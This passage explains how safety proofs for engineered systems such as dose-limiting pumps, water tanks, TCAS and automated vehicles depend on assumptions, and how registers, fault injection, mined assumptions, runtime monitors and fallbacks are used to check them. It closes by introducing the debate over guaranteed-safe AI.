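Li and colleagues chose 104 papers from 2014 to 2024, of which 43 were about verification, 36 about control and 25 about checks that run during operation. From each paper they copied out the guarantees (321 in total), the assumptions behind them (423) and any statement of what happens if an assumption fails. They labelled the assumptions using a set of 14 tags in four categories. An assumption could have several tags, so the percentages below are shares of the 637 tags assigned.

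| Category | Share of tags | What the assumptions concern |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | 53.8% | How the model simplifies the system and how well it fits |
| External constraints | 19.0% | Other agents, people, faults, and outside tools such as simulators |
| Physical | 18.7% | Physics, limits of motors and brakes, starting state, timing |
| Sensing and perception | 8.5% | Sensor noise and delay, reliability of object detection |

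The last row amounts to about 54 tags, or one for every two papers, even though nearly all the machines in this field act on sensor readings. Safety was the most common kind of guarantee, but perception assumptions appeared less often behind safety guarantees than behind performance guarantees. The Glycemic Safety Tube theorem has the same gap, because it in effect treats the glucose reading as perfect. Li and colleagues cite a paper by Yang and Ozay as an exception, because its guarantee explicitly depends on a limit on lost measurements.

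A count of stated assumptions is only indirect evidence about unstated ones. Li and colleagues' search terms favoured work on modelling and verification, and they double-coded only 10–20% of the sample. Their broadest tag, for how a model simplifies the system, accounts for 35.5% of the total and may include some assumptions about sensing. Researchers may also know what they assume about a sensor but leave it out to save space. The 8.5% is therefore a poor measure of what engineers overlook. It is more useful as a measure of what a reader can learn from the papers, which matters to anyone who wants to reuse a guarantee.

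Li and colleagues make four recommendations:

- State whether the guarantee depends on where the system starts. If it does, describe the permitted starting states and how the result changes with the size of that set.
- Give limits for sensor noise, delay, lost readings and missed objects, and show what happens as those limits tighten or loosen.
- Describe the neural network in numbers, for example its calibration error or a bound on how fast its output can change.
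- Report random uncertainty in a fixed form that names its sources and the acceptable risk.

For the last of these they suggest

Pr_D[ Pr_Ω[guarantee] ≥ 1 − α ] ≥ 1 − δ

where D is the collection of data before deployment and Ω is chance during operation. With α = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, at least 95% of possible data collections would produce a system that keeps its guarantee on at least 99% of runs. This separates the risk of unlucky data from the risk of an unlucky run. It leaves out the risk that the hospital differs from the place where the engineers collected their data, which remains an ordinary assumption.

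### An assumption register

The assumptions behind TCAS, a device that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend, are usable because they can be checked against real air traffic. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson recorded these assumptions while taking part in the device's certification, and she gives several in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (2015). The designers assumed that commercial aircraft fly at up to 600 knots, so TCAS must handle two aircraft closing at up to 1,200 knots. They also assumed that traffic might reach 24 aircraft within five nautical miles by 1990 and would get no denser for the next 20 years, so TCAS must handle that density too. This second assumption covers traffic only until about 2010.

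An *assumption register* is a list of such statements with the information people need to act on them. For the hypothetical dose limiter, after its designer has replaced the clock with a timer, one entry might be:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | The timer never runs more than 1% fast |
| Scope | This pump model, between 5 and 40 °C, on mains or battery power |
| Evidence | A 30-day bench test of 50 timers, none of which gained more than 0.2% |
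| Owner | The hardware team, which repeats the test if it changes the timer chip |
| What is lost if it fails | The limit of 10 units in any real hour |

Recording assumptions in a register is easier than thinking of them. *HiddenLens* (Singh, Suman and Patidar, 2026) uses language models to look for hidden assumptions in written requirements. It defines a hidden assumption as anything that a competent software architect would have to take for granted to build the requirement correctly, but that the requirement does not state. For example, "Nurses can update patient status in real time" does not specify how much delay is acceptable. On 312 requirements with 847 hidden assumptions, the method found 78% of the assumptions, and 81% of its suggestions were correct.

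An analyst who relied on it would miss more than one in five assumptions. The real miss rate is probably higher, because the 78% counts only assumptions that human annotators had already identified. The 312 published requirements are also synthetic, and a vague word like "quickly" is much easier to spot than the assumption that time never goes backwards.

### Checking for contradictions

Contradictory assumptions make a proof worthless, because anything follows from them. Suppose one team assumes P, "every message arrives within one second", and another assumes that P is false. Let Q be any statement at all:

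P, therefore P or Q.

P or Q, and not P, therefore Q.

If the assumptions about a pump contradict each other, engineers can prove that it never gives an overdose, but they can also prove that it always gives one. Such a contradiction is hard to see in a list of 50 assumptions, and the proof checker still reports success, as it did for SP1's vacuous theorem about the SLTI instruction.

One concrete situation in which every assumption holds is enough to show that the assumptions are consistent. A constraint solver can search for one, or an engineer can check each assumption against the records of a normal afternoon on the ward. The situation should also require the system to act, for instance by including a request that the limiter has to block. Consistent assumptions can still exclude most real situations, as the glucose theorem's conditions seemed to exclude many ordinary meals.

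The check needs repeating whenever part of the system changes. Gopinath lists jointly satisfiable assumptions among the requirements for moving an AI system from one version to the next. If the old software assumes that a glucose feed is in milligrams per decilitre and the new software assumes millimoles per litre, either assumption can hold alone, but both can't hold for the same feed.

### Removing one assumption at a time

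A proof may also include assumptions it doesn't need. An engineer can check for these by deleting or weakening one assumption, keeping the others and trying the proof again. If the proof still succeeds, the original assumption can be dropped. If it fails, the engineer should look for a counterexample, because the prover may have stopped without finding a proof that exists.

The limiter's timer turns out to have no margin. If the timer runs at 1 + r times the true speed, two doses in the same real hour can be up to 60(1 + r) minutes apart on the timer. A program that looks back W minutes counts both only if

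60(1 + r) ≤ W

With W = 60, any timer that runs fast breaks the proof. The register allows timers to run up to 1% fast, so a nurse could give two full doses about 59.4 minutes apart. Looking back 61 minutes instead makes the proof work for any r up to 1/60, or about 1.7%, but some patients would wait an extra minute.

| Assumption | Effect of weakening it | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| The timer never runs fast | Two full doses can fall within an hour | Look back 61 minutes |
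| The pump delivers no more than it records | If it delivers 2% too much, the patient gets up to 10.2 units | Cap the recorded total at 9.8 units |
| The record keeps every dose for an hour | One lost entry can allow 20 units | Keep a second copy |
| Nurses make at most 20 requests an hour | None | Delete the assumption |

An engineer who stopped here would miss combinations, such as the sensor error and the strong insulin response, which caused harm only when they occurred together. Ten assumptions make 45 pairs, so testing every pair is usually practical.

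### Malformed inputs, injected faults and old recordings

Proofs tend to describe inputs as people expect them to be. The limiter's proof assumes that a dose is a positive number. If a tester requests −10 units right after a dose of 10, the recorded total falls to zero and the program allows another 10. The pump can't take back the first dose, so the patient has received 20 units. Fuzzing, which found the lean-zip bugs, automates the search for such inputs. To catch this error, it must check how much drug actually leaves the pump as well as whether the program crashes.

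In *fault injection*, testers cause a failure on purpose. The pump has to deliver each dose and save a record of it, and testers might cut the power between those two steps. If the program delivers first, the dose is never recorded and the patient may get it twice. If it saves first, the record may contain a dose that the patient never received, which is the safer error for an opioid. Testers can also duplicate messages, fill the disk or set the clock back. Most of the bugs in the 2017 study of three verified distributed systems were in the code that such tests exercise.

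Engineers can also check an assumption against recordings from real use and count how often it was false. This works well for assumptions about the environment but less well for the whole control loop, because a recording can't show how the patient would have responded to a different dose.

Finding no violations of an assumption only limits how often it is likely to fail. If it holds in n independent hours of recordings, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n per hour. With 3,000 clean hours, the true rate could still be one failure in 1,000 hours. At that rate, the assumption would fail about every two days on a ward that runs 20 pumps around the clock. Leveson (2026) makes the more basic point in *Safety-III* that continued success shows a practice to be safe only under the conditions people have already met.

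### Mining assumptions from simulations

Sometimes engineers have a simulator and a requirement but don't know what the requirement demands of the environment. Mohammadinejad, Deshmukh and Puranic (2020), in *Mining Environment Assumptions for Cyber-Physical System Models*, describe a way to work it out:

1. Generate random input signals and simulate the system's response to each.
2. Label an input "good" if the output meets the requirement and "bad" if it doesn't.
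3. Search for a formula about the input that separates the good from the bad, trying short formulas first.
4. Search for an input that satisfies the formula but still produces a bad output. If there is one, add it to the bad examples and return to step 3. If the search finds none within its budget, stop.

The method was tested on a model of a car's automatic transmission. The engine had to stay at or below 4,500 revolutions per minute and the car at or below 120 miles per hour. From 300 throttle signals, the program learned that the throttle must stay below 40.4281 between times 240 and 480 in the simulation. This condition correctly classified 98% of another 300 signals.

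An engineer can read and question such a formula, which is an advantage over a neural network that predicts failures. But 98% accuracy means about six mistakes in 300, and an assumption used in a proof has to be right every time. Taken literally, the formula also allows full throttle at any other time, so it probably reflects the kinds of signal in the sample. Step 4 helps, but failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove there is none.

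A mined assumption can also be stricter than necessary. In a model that Mohammadinejad and colleagues built, the output went wrong if a second input fell below zero within three seconds of the first. The program learned to forbid this for five seconds, probably because the training signals included no gaps between three and five seconds long.

*EPIcuRus*, another tool, addresses the lack of proof by using a model checker to confirm its assumptions. According to *Combining Genetic Programming and Model Checking to Generate Environment Assumptions* (2021), its early version produced sound but rather simple assumptions. The newer version generates more complex formulas by repeatedly altering and selecting candidates. It found assumptions for 18 requirements of aerospace benchmark models from Lockheed Martin and for one requirement of a satellite's attitude control. However, model checking is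 often inconclusive when a formula combines several variables, so the more informative assumptions are harder to confirm.

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, calculate the assumption directly from a model. Their example is an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway using a camera and a neural network. They first check the controller and the aircraft's movement with perfect vision, which exposes errors unrelated to the network. Then they work backwards from the states in which the aircraft leaves the taxiway and rule out every sequence of network outputs that could lead there.

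The result is the *weakest assumption*. A network keeps the modelled aircraft on the taxiway if and only if it satisfies this assumption, so the assumption excludes no network that is safe in the model. Proving that a real network and camera satisfy it is infeasible, but engineers can train and test networks against it. The assumption refers to the aircraft's true position, which the aircraft doesn't know. A version that uses only the network's estimates is stricter and may reject safe behaviour.

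All these methods can find assumptions only about things the model includes. A program that mined the model of the original dose limiter for assumptions would never find the one that the clock must not go backward.

### Leveson's leading indicators

Some assumptions are true at deployment and become false later. Before the 2002 midair collision over Überlingen, Germany, the designers of the collision-avoidance arrangements had assumed that two controllers would be on duty and that airlines trained pilots to obey TCAS if a controller contradicted it. Leveson reports that the control centre had for some time not kept two controllers on duty at night, and that the training assumption had long been false at the airline involved. Apparently nobody was responsible for checking whether either assumption still held.

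A *leading indicator*, in Leveson's sense, is a warning sign that a safety assumption is failing or weakening. Each indicator comes with the assumption behind it, how and when to check that assumption, and what to do if it fails. For example, after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, NASA set up an independent authority to approve exceptions to technical rules. If approvals became slow, engineers might start bypassing the authority. The indicator is how long an approval takes, and if that time rises, the response is to find the cause and change the process.

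Leveson's approach has three other elements. *Shaping actions* keep an assumption true, such as an interlock that forces two steps into the right order. *Hedging actions* prepare for the case where the assumption fails. *Signposts* are foreseeable changes, such as a new type of aircraft, that should trigger a review planned in advance.

Deciding beforehand how to respond to a warning is important because people explain warnings away. An audit of the Bhopal chemical plant listed many of its faults two years before the 1984 disaster, but the company didn't make sure that anyone fixed them. When staff switched off the refrigeration, they also raised the temperature at which the alarm would sound.

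Leveson would choose what to watch by asking whether an assumption could plausibly fail during the system's life, without estimating a probability. One reason is the Boeing 787's batteries, which were assumed to fail dangerously once in 10 million flight hours but did so twice in the first 52,000. Nearly everything is possible, so this test alone would produce a very long list. Leveson ranks the entries by the severity of the harm and argues that most need only an occasional check. An analysis of the NASA authority produced 250 risks, compared with the 600 measurements the shuttle programme was already collecting every month.

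There is little evidence that such programmes prevent accidents. A related method identified 43 warning signs at a drinking-water plant, 37 of them new to the plant, and its managers adopted 14. This shows that the method finds signs operators consider worth watching. Leveson describes the experience with TCAS as anecdotal and calls for more careful evaluation.

### ISO 21448 and UL 4600

Two safety standards for automated vehicles include parts of this work. ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as a camera that works as designed but can't pick out a pedestrian against a low sun. It classifies driving situations as known or unknown, and as hazardous or not. Developers have to reduce the risk from known hazardous situations, look for unknown ones, and keep watching for them after the vehicle is on the road.

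UL 4600 requires a *safety case*, which UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a product is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The current edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), requires the argument to cover roads, services and maintenance if the vehicle's safety depends on them. This makes it harder to omit an assumption on the grounds that another department is responsible for it.

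The Robot Report noted that the standard's first edition set no pass mark for safety and no benchmarks for road tests. Meeting the standard therefore depends heavily on how good the argument is. UL also describes its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient." It describes its lists of things to consider as non-exhaustive and expects design teams to add to them.

### Incomplete lists

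A critic could reply that this admission undermines the whole exercise. McCarthy's qualification problem implies that no list of assumptions is complete, and the assumption that causes an accident may well be one nobody wrote down. A long register could even make things worse if people thought it was complete.

Engineers can roughly estimate how many assumptions they have missed, using a method that software inspectors sometimes borrow from ecologists, who use it to count fish. Suppose two teams list a system's assumptions separately, one finding 20 and the other 15, with 10 on both lists. The estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. The teams have found 25 between them, so about five are missing. The method assumes that the teams work independently. Engineers with similar training overlook similar things, so the true number is probably higher, and the estimate doesn't include assumptions that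 neither team could have imagined.

An incomplete list is still useful because engineers can test each entry separately. They can test the timer and the record even if they haven't thought of the second pump, and fix any false assumptions they find before a patient is involved. They can also measure directly whether the requirement is met, which catches some failures whose causes nobody listed. On the night of the clock change, a separate flow meter with its own timer would have registered 20 units in ten minutes. Leveson warns about checks that wait for the hazard itself, and this one would probably have come too late for that patient, but the engineers would have known to add the clock to the register.

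## Checking assumptions while the system runs

A *monitor* is a program that checks during operation whether an assumption still holds. A *fallback* is the simpler or more cautious behaviour a system switches to when the assumption fails or nobody can confirm it. A flow meter's reading would have come too late to help the dose limiter's patient, but a check on the clock could have blocked the second dose.

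Engineers who write monitors by hand can check only the assumptions they have thought of. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) reduces this problem by deriving the monitor from the model used in the proof.

### From a proved model to a monitor

Their example is a water tank that must never overflow. The tank has a capacity of m litres and currently contains x litres. A controller sets the flow f, which is positive when the tank fills and negative when it drains, at least once every ε seconds. In the model, the controller always chooses f between −1 and (m − x)/ε litres a second. The core of the proof is that even if the controller then waits the full ε seconds, the tank gains at most m − x litres, which is the room left.

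The obvious monitor would sound an alarm when the level passes m, but by then the tank has overflowed. Mitsch and Platzer's monitor tests whether the model can explain what has just happened. It compares two successive measurements, with x as the earlier level and x⁺, f⁺ and t⁺ as the later level, the flow and the time elapsed. The change fits the model if

−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε

x⁺ = x + f⁺·t⁺

x ≥ 0, x⁺ ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε

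Suppose a 100-litre tank contains 95 litres, and its controller runs every ten seconds. The highest permitted flow is 0.5 litres a second. If the controller sets the flow to 0.4, the tank should contain 99 litres ten seconds later. A reading of 99.8 is still safe, but it is 0.8 litres higher than the model predicts. Perhaps a valve is letting in more water than it should. The proof no longer covers this tank, and the monitor detects this before any water spills.

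A theorem prover produces these conditions by trying to prove that the model allows the second measurement to follow the first. It can't finish the proof for arbitrary measurements, and the conditions left unproved become the monitor. If the real measurements meet those conditions, the proof is complete for that step. Mitsch and Platzer prove that if the system starts in a permitted state and every step passes, every measured state is safe.

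They derive two other monitors in the same way. One checks each command before it reaches the valves and replaces a forbidden command with a safe one, so engineers can use an unverified controller. The other predicts whether the tank could overflow before the next check if the physics differs from the model by up to a stated amount. Without a limit on this difference, no monitor can guarantee anything about what happens between measurements.

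Real sensors are imprecise, so a monitor that required exact equality would fail almost constantly. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018), by the same two researchers, extends the method to measurements and motors with known error limits. However, a leak smaller than the permitted error then passes the check.

Derived monitors can include conditions that nobody listed. In the dose limiter's model, time only moves forward. If that model includes the clock reading, a monitor derived from it will require each reading to be at least as late as the one before, so the reading of 1:05 after 1:55 will fail. The method can't produce checks for things the model leaves out, such as a second pump.

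Other researchers try to keep the proof and the monitor consistent. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes earlier work in which engineers write each assumption about the environment once, then use the same text for both model checking and monitoring. Language models can now draft monitoring rules from written requirements. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats these drafts as proposals that still need checking and does not count them as evidence of safety.

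### Established, violated or unknown

Suppose the limiter's manufacturer adds a monitor that raises an alarm if the clock goes backwards. In spring, the clock jumps forward from 2:00 to 3:00. A patient gets 10 units at 1:55. Ten minutes later the clock reads 3:05, and the program looks for doses since 2:05, finds none and allows another 10. The patient has again received 20 units in ten minutes, and the monitor raised no alarm. The proof assumes that the clock advances at the same rate as real time, but the monitor checks only that it doesn't go backwards.

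The lack of an alarm shows that an assumption holds only if someone has established that the monitor catches every violation of it. Gopinath makes this point and proposes that monitors distinguish three conditions. For the limiter's clock, a monitor with an independent timer could apply them like this:

| Verdict | What the monitor has found | What the limiter does |
|---|---|---|
| Established | Since the last check, the clock and the timer have advanced by the same amount | Applies its normal rule |
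| Violated | The clock has advanced 61 minutes and the timer one minute | Blocks doses and alerts a nurse |
| Unknown | The timer has sent no reading since somebody changed its battery | Asks a nurse to confirm when the last dose was |

A monitor with only two outcomes would have to count the last row as "no alarm". Gopinath also classes stale, ambiguous and unauthenticated evidence as unknown. Heartbeat entries in an audit log similarly make it possible to tell a broken log from one with no events to record.

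Even an "established" assumption, one that held when the monitor checked it, may fail before the next action finishes, as happened in Amazon's 2025 outage. Gopinath therefore asks for a further argument that the assumption will hold during that interval, such as a limit on how fast the condition can change. Periodic checks can't protect an irreversible action if the assumption it depends on can fail arbitrarily fast.

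### What no monitor can observe

*Science of Safe AI* (2025), a US National Science Foundation workshop report, describes the limitation of run-time monitoring as the lack of ground truth during operation. GlucOS, for example, can check a glucose reading only against its own calculation, and the limiter can't detect a dose given by syringe.

Gopinath suggests three ways to handle such assumptions: outside evidence, cautious limits or a weaker claim. A patient can get outside evidence about a glucose sensor from a finger-prick test. A designer can set a cautious limit by choosing a dosing target that tolerates a large sensor error. The weaker claim is that the pump gives the correct dose for the reading it receives. This leaves out what patients care about most, but it is true, and a hospital can tell from it what still needs checking.

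Monitors also rely on assumptions. In *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems*, Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues (2021) describe a monitor they built to intercept dangerous insulin commands. The monitor uses the same sensor readings as the controller, and the researchers assume that those readings are free of faults or protected by other means. A sensor that reads too high could therefore cause errors in both the controller and the monitor at once.

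### Combining the confidence of several monitors

Often a monitor can only estimate how likely an assumption is to hold. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, turn several such estimates into one:

1. Verify the system, and write down which combination of assumptions is enough for safety.
2. Build a monitor for each assumption and calibrate it, so that when it reports 80% confidence the assumption holds about 80% of the time.
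3. Combine the monitors' outputs according to the logical formula from the first step.

If safety needs two assumptions to hold, and the monitors report confidences of 0.9 and 0.8 in them, multiplying gives 0.72. Averaging gives 0.85, which is too high because the weaker assumption alone holds only 80% of the time. The difference grows when one assumption is very likely violated. For confidences of 0.9 and 0.1, the product is 0.09 and the average is 0.5.

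Multiplying the confidences treats the assumptions as independent, but Ruchkin and colleagues warn about failures with a shared cause. When both assumptions must hold, a shared cause makes the product too low. The true probability in the first example lies between 0.7 and 0.8 however the assumptions are connected. Shared causes are more dangerous in redundant designs, which need only one of two sensors to work. The sensors may fail together, like network links that share a switch. With the confidences from the first example, the chance of losing both sensors would be calculated as 2% but could be as high as 10%.

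Ruchkin and colleagues tested the method in simulation on an underpowered car that had to climb a hill within a time limit and an underwater vehicle that had to stay within range of a pipeline. Each system had two monitors. One estimated whether the verification covered the system's starting or current state, and the other tested whether the system's recent motion fitted the model. The scores below give the chance that a monitor's confidence is higher for a safe case than for an unsafe one. Guessing would score 0.5.

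| Method | Car | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| First monitor alone | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Second monitor alone | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Weighted average | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Product | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Logistic regression, trained on both monitors together | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Bayesian estimate, trained on both monitors together | 0.76 | 0.92 |

Combining the monitors helped in every case, though for the vehicle, most methods of combining them did little better than the first monitor alone. The assumptions were well chosen, because when they failed, the car reached the top in time in only 18% of cases and the vehicle stayed in range in only 6%.

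The monitors were less trustworthy when they reported high confidence. Ruchkin and colleagues retuned them to be more cautious. One of the car's monitors became more cautious on average, but more overconfident when it reported at least 90% confidence. Overconfidence matters most in this range because confidence near 100% would persuade an operator to carry on. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such monitors for early warning and leaving the final decision about safety to something else.

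### Conformal prediction

Some statistical methods come with a proved limit on their error rate. *Conformal prediction* adds a margin of error to the output of any prediction program. For a chosen error rate α, it promises that

P(the prediction set contains the true value) ≥ 1 − α

An app might forecast glucose half an hour ahead. Its developers collect 99 past forecasts, work out how far each was from the true value, and sort the errors by size. For α = 10%, they take the 90th smallest error, say 20 mg/dL. A forecast of 130 then becomes "between 110 and 150".

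If the new case is like the old ones, the interval has a 90% chance of containing the true value. When the errors are ranked by size, the new error is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 places among the old ones. In 90 of those places it is no larger than the 90th error, so the interval contains the true value. This holds even if the forecasting program is a neural network that nobody understands.

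The condition "like the old ones" is called *exchangeability*. It means that the order of the data carries no information. If someone shuffled the 99 old cases and the new one, nobody could tell from the numbers which was new. Successive readings from one patient aren't exchangeable, because glucose rises after a meal and the order of the readings reflects that. Data from before and after a change of sensor aren't exchangeable either.

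The next table shows how coverage falls. It assumes that the forecast errors are normally distributed around zero during calibration and that the app keeps its 20 mg/dL margin.

| Change after calibration | Share of intervals that contain the true value |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| Errors become twice as large | 59% |
| Every forecast is a further 20 mg/dL too high | 50% |
| Every forecast is a further 40 mg/dL too high | 5% |

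The app would still label each interval "90%".

The guarantee also covers only the average over all cases. If intervals contain the true value 95% of the time on ordinary days and 45% of the time during exercise, and exercise makes up a tenth of cases, average coverage is 90%. A 90% guarantee then holds, but it is of little use during exercise. If exercise rises to 40% of cases, average coverage drops to 75%.

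Newer tools with other statistical guarantees have a similar condition. *SENTIL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) presents a monitor that estimates the probability that a system meets a requirement, such as keeping a safe distance for the next ten seconds. It learns the sensor's noise from pairs of true and measured values, generates many possible true signals for each reading, and counts how many satisfy the requirement. About 18,400 samples are enough to be 95% sure of an estimate to within one percentage point, but that margin covers only sampling error. The calibration pairs must also come from representative conditions, and if the sensor later develops a fault, the monitor will still calculate a precise probability, using a noise model that no longer matches the sensor.

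### Betting against exchangeability

Exchangeability can be tested while the system runs. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes the test as a game in which a bettor starts with a stake of 1. For each new case, the program calculates p, the share of errors on the old cases and the new one that are at least as large as the new error. A small p means that the new error is unusually large. If the data are exchangeable, p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

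Before each case, the bettor can choose a bet that multiplies the stake by

1.5 − p

The stake grows by 40% if p is 0.1 and shrinks by 40% if p is 0.9. As long as the data are exchangeable, the stake stays the same on average, so the game is fair. If the stake grows a great deal, the data have probably changed.

If a bettor starts with a stake of 1 and plays a fair game, the stake has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. To see why, suppose the bettor stops on reaching 100, and let q be the probability that this happens. The stake is never negative, so its average final value is at least 100 × q. Because the game is fair, that average can't be above 1, so q is at most 1/100. An alarm set to go off at 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever giving a false alarm, however long the monitor runs.

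If a change makes p equal 0.1 every time, a new stake passes 100 after 14 cases, since 1.4¹⁴ ≈ 111. But a stake that has been on the same bet for 100 ordinary cases has typically shrunk to about 0.01, and needs another 28 cases after the change to pass 100. Prinster and colleagues therefore split the stake among three options: betting on small values of p, betting on large ones and not betting.

The 1% limit applies only to false alarms. The test isn't guaranteed to catch a change, so if the stake stays low, exchangeability is still unknown in Gopinath's sense. The test also requires the true values. For a glucose forecast, these arrive half an hour later, though only as the sensor measures them. Confirming a prediction of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, can take much longer.

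Many changes are harmless, and a standard test sounds the alarm for those too. Prinster and colleagues' method gives the old cases new weights so that they resemble the new population. They illustrate it with simulated data that stand for patients of different ages at risk of sepsis:

- When the patients became somewhat younger, the method adapted and raised no alarm.
- When they became much older than those in the training data, it raised an alarm.
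- When the link between age and risk changed, as it might with a new microbe that is especially severe in children, it raised an alarm. A second test, which looked only at ages, found no change, and this pointed to the cause.

Prinster and colleagues also report better results than existing methods on real datasets. But their method adds the assumption that the weights correctly describe the change in the population. They disclose that earlier versions of the paper left out a condition that their theory needs. They have since added it, and say that the experimental results are unaffected. The proof behind a monitor can evidently depend on unstated assumptions too.

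### A bet on a safety certificate

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of bet to check a safety proof directly. A *barrier certificate* assigns each state of a system a number B that is never negative and is at least 1 in every unsafe state. By the same reasoning as for the bettor's stake, if B is not expected to rise from one step to the next, a system that starts at B = 0.1 has at most a 10% chance of ever becoming unsafe.

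When a program learns B from data, the condition that B is not expected to rise may be false in places, or may become false when the environment changes. The monitor bets on a rise. After each step it multiplies its stake by

1 + λ × (change in B)

where λ is the size of the bet, chosen from past steps. If the certificate is valid, the chance of a false alarm during a run stays below a chosen limit.

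Cao and colleagues tested this on three simulated systems and on a robot policy, a neural network that turns images and instructions into movements. The monitor, combined with an intervention planned in advance, reduced the number of unsafe runs and added 0.43 milliseconds to each step.

The monitor can still be too late. To keep the stake from going negative, λ is never more than 1/B, so the stake can grow at most tenfold during a steady climb from B = 0.1 to B = 1. With a 1% limit on false alarms, the stake must grow a hundredfold before the monitor raises an alarm. If B reaches 1 at the edge of the safe region, the system crosses that edge with no alarm. The monitor does better when B goes up and down, because it can stop betting during the falls. Cao and colleagues say that it detects evidence against the certificate and is not meant to predict every unsafe event.

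Engineers can also vary the alarm threshold during a run. In the default setting, a run lasts 400 steps and the threshold starts about 55 times higher than it ends, so brief disturbances at the start seldom trigger the alarm. Starting lower gives earlier warnings, but a threshold below the standard one provably can't keep the same limit on false alarms in every case.

### Detecting a failure in time

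As with the opioid pump, a correct alarm is useful only if

time to detect + time to switch < time to harm

Suppose the 100-litre tank's inlet valve jams open and lets in 1 litre a second. The monitor checks every two seconds and raises an alarm after two failed checks in a row. If the valve jams just after a check, detection takes four seconds. An emergency valve needs another three seconds to close. If the tank holds 90 litres when the valve jams, it would take ten seconds to fill, so the emergency valve closes in time and the level stops at 97. A tank holding 95 litres fills in five seconds, and two litres spill even though the monitor and the emergency valve both worked as designed.

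The guarantee holds only if the controller never fills the tank above 93 litres. The monitor has changed how people can use the tank, and its designers need to know the time to harm before choosing the normal operating limits.

Time to harm must be measured to the last moment when switching still helps, which may come well before the harm itself. If a faulty controller would bring a patient's glucose to a dangerous level in 60 minutes, but the insulin given in the first 20 is enough to cause that, the monitor has 20 minutes to act. Zhou and colleagues build their insulin monitor around this gap between fault and hazard. In simulations with 20 patient profiles and deliberately faulty controllers, its corrections prevented the hazard 54% of the time, which is a substantial benefit but not a guarantee of safety.

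*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) proposes that engineers specify a deadline, signal, update rate, threshold, response and responsible person for each monitored condition. These fields would fit easily into an assumption register. The paper also proposes that engineers specify what happens when the monitor itself fails, for example because its data are out of date or it produces too many alerts.

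### The cost of false alarms

A glucose monitor that checks every five minutes makes 288 checks a day. If each has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the expected number is

288 × 0.001 = 0.288 a day, or about two a week

Ten such monitors on one patient would produce about 20 false alarms a week. If the assumption fails once a year, a single monitor gives about 105 false alarms for each real one. People who get used to dismissing false alarms will probably dismiss the real one too, just as doctors override most allergy warnings.

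When the system responds to alarms automatically, nobody can ignore them, but each false alarm directly interferes with the system's work. An insulin pump may withhold insulin that the patient needs, and a robot may stop in the middle of a task.

Requiring several failed checks in a row reduces false alarms but uses up time that the system may not have. It also helps less than it would if the checks were independent, because whatever disturbed one reading has often disturbed the next. If a system runs 288 separate checks on its first day, each with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm that day is 25%. A betting test can keep the chance of any false alarm to 1% over the whole life of the system. However, it has to collect evidence over many cases, so it suits slow changes such as an ageing sensor better than sudden faults such as a jammed valve.

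### Simplex and the choice of fallback

Many systems with monitors follow the *Simplex* design, which Seto and colleagues described in 1998. A complex controller that nobody has fully verified does the normal work, while a much simpler, verified controller stands by. A switch hands control to the simple controller before the system reaches a state from which it could no longer recover. The safety proof only has to cover the simple controller and the switch, so the complex controller can be a neural network. ModelPlex monitors can do the switching. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains that, unlike ordinary Simplex monitors, they are derived by a prover from the verified model and check the physical surroundings as well as the controller.

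Switching to the simple controller works well when the complex controller is at fault. It is less reliable when the environment has changed, because the simple controller's proof also depends on assumptions about the environment. Gopinath's rule is that a fallback's guarantee can't simply rely on the assumption whose failure triggered the switch. For example, if a tank's inlet valve has jammed open, a verified command to close it will have no effect.

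Mitsch and Platzer prove that the fallback keeps the system safe after a bad command, because the monitor stops the command before it takes effect. When the physical system deviates from the model, they prove only that the fallback would have worked if it had started when the deviation began. The monitor doesn't detect the deviation until the next measurement, so safety in the meantime depends on the prediction monitor and its limit on how far reality can differ from the model.

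| Failed assumption | Fallback that fails with it | Better fallback | What the better fallback assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The glucose sensor is accurate | A simpler dosing program that uses the same sensor | A fixed background dose and a request for a finger-prick test | The background dose suits the patient, and the patient responds |
| The network delivers commands on time | A stop command from the controller | A permission that expires inside the pump | The pump's timer works |
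| The clock keeps step with real time | Counting doses over two hours by the same clock | No further dose until a nurse confirms the time of the last one | The nurse has a correct record and a correct watch |

The entries in the last column are also assumptions, and some of them need monitors. Designers can't remove every assumption, but they can look for fallbacks whose assumptions are unlikely to fail when the original one does. This means checking for less obvious connections. For example, if the tank's emergency valve needs power to close and shares a supply with the inlet valve, one blown fuse could jam the inlet valve open and leave both valves open.

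## The dispute over proving advanced AI safe

A safety proof for a water tank needs a model of one tank and a few valves. Some researchers want similar proofs for AI systems that write software, run power grids or act for people online, and whose environment can include much of society. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave this family of proposals its name. Its seventeen authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark.

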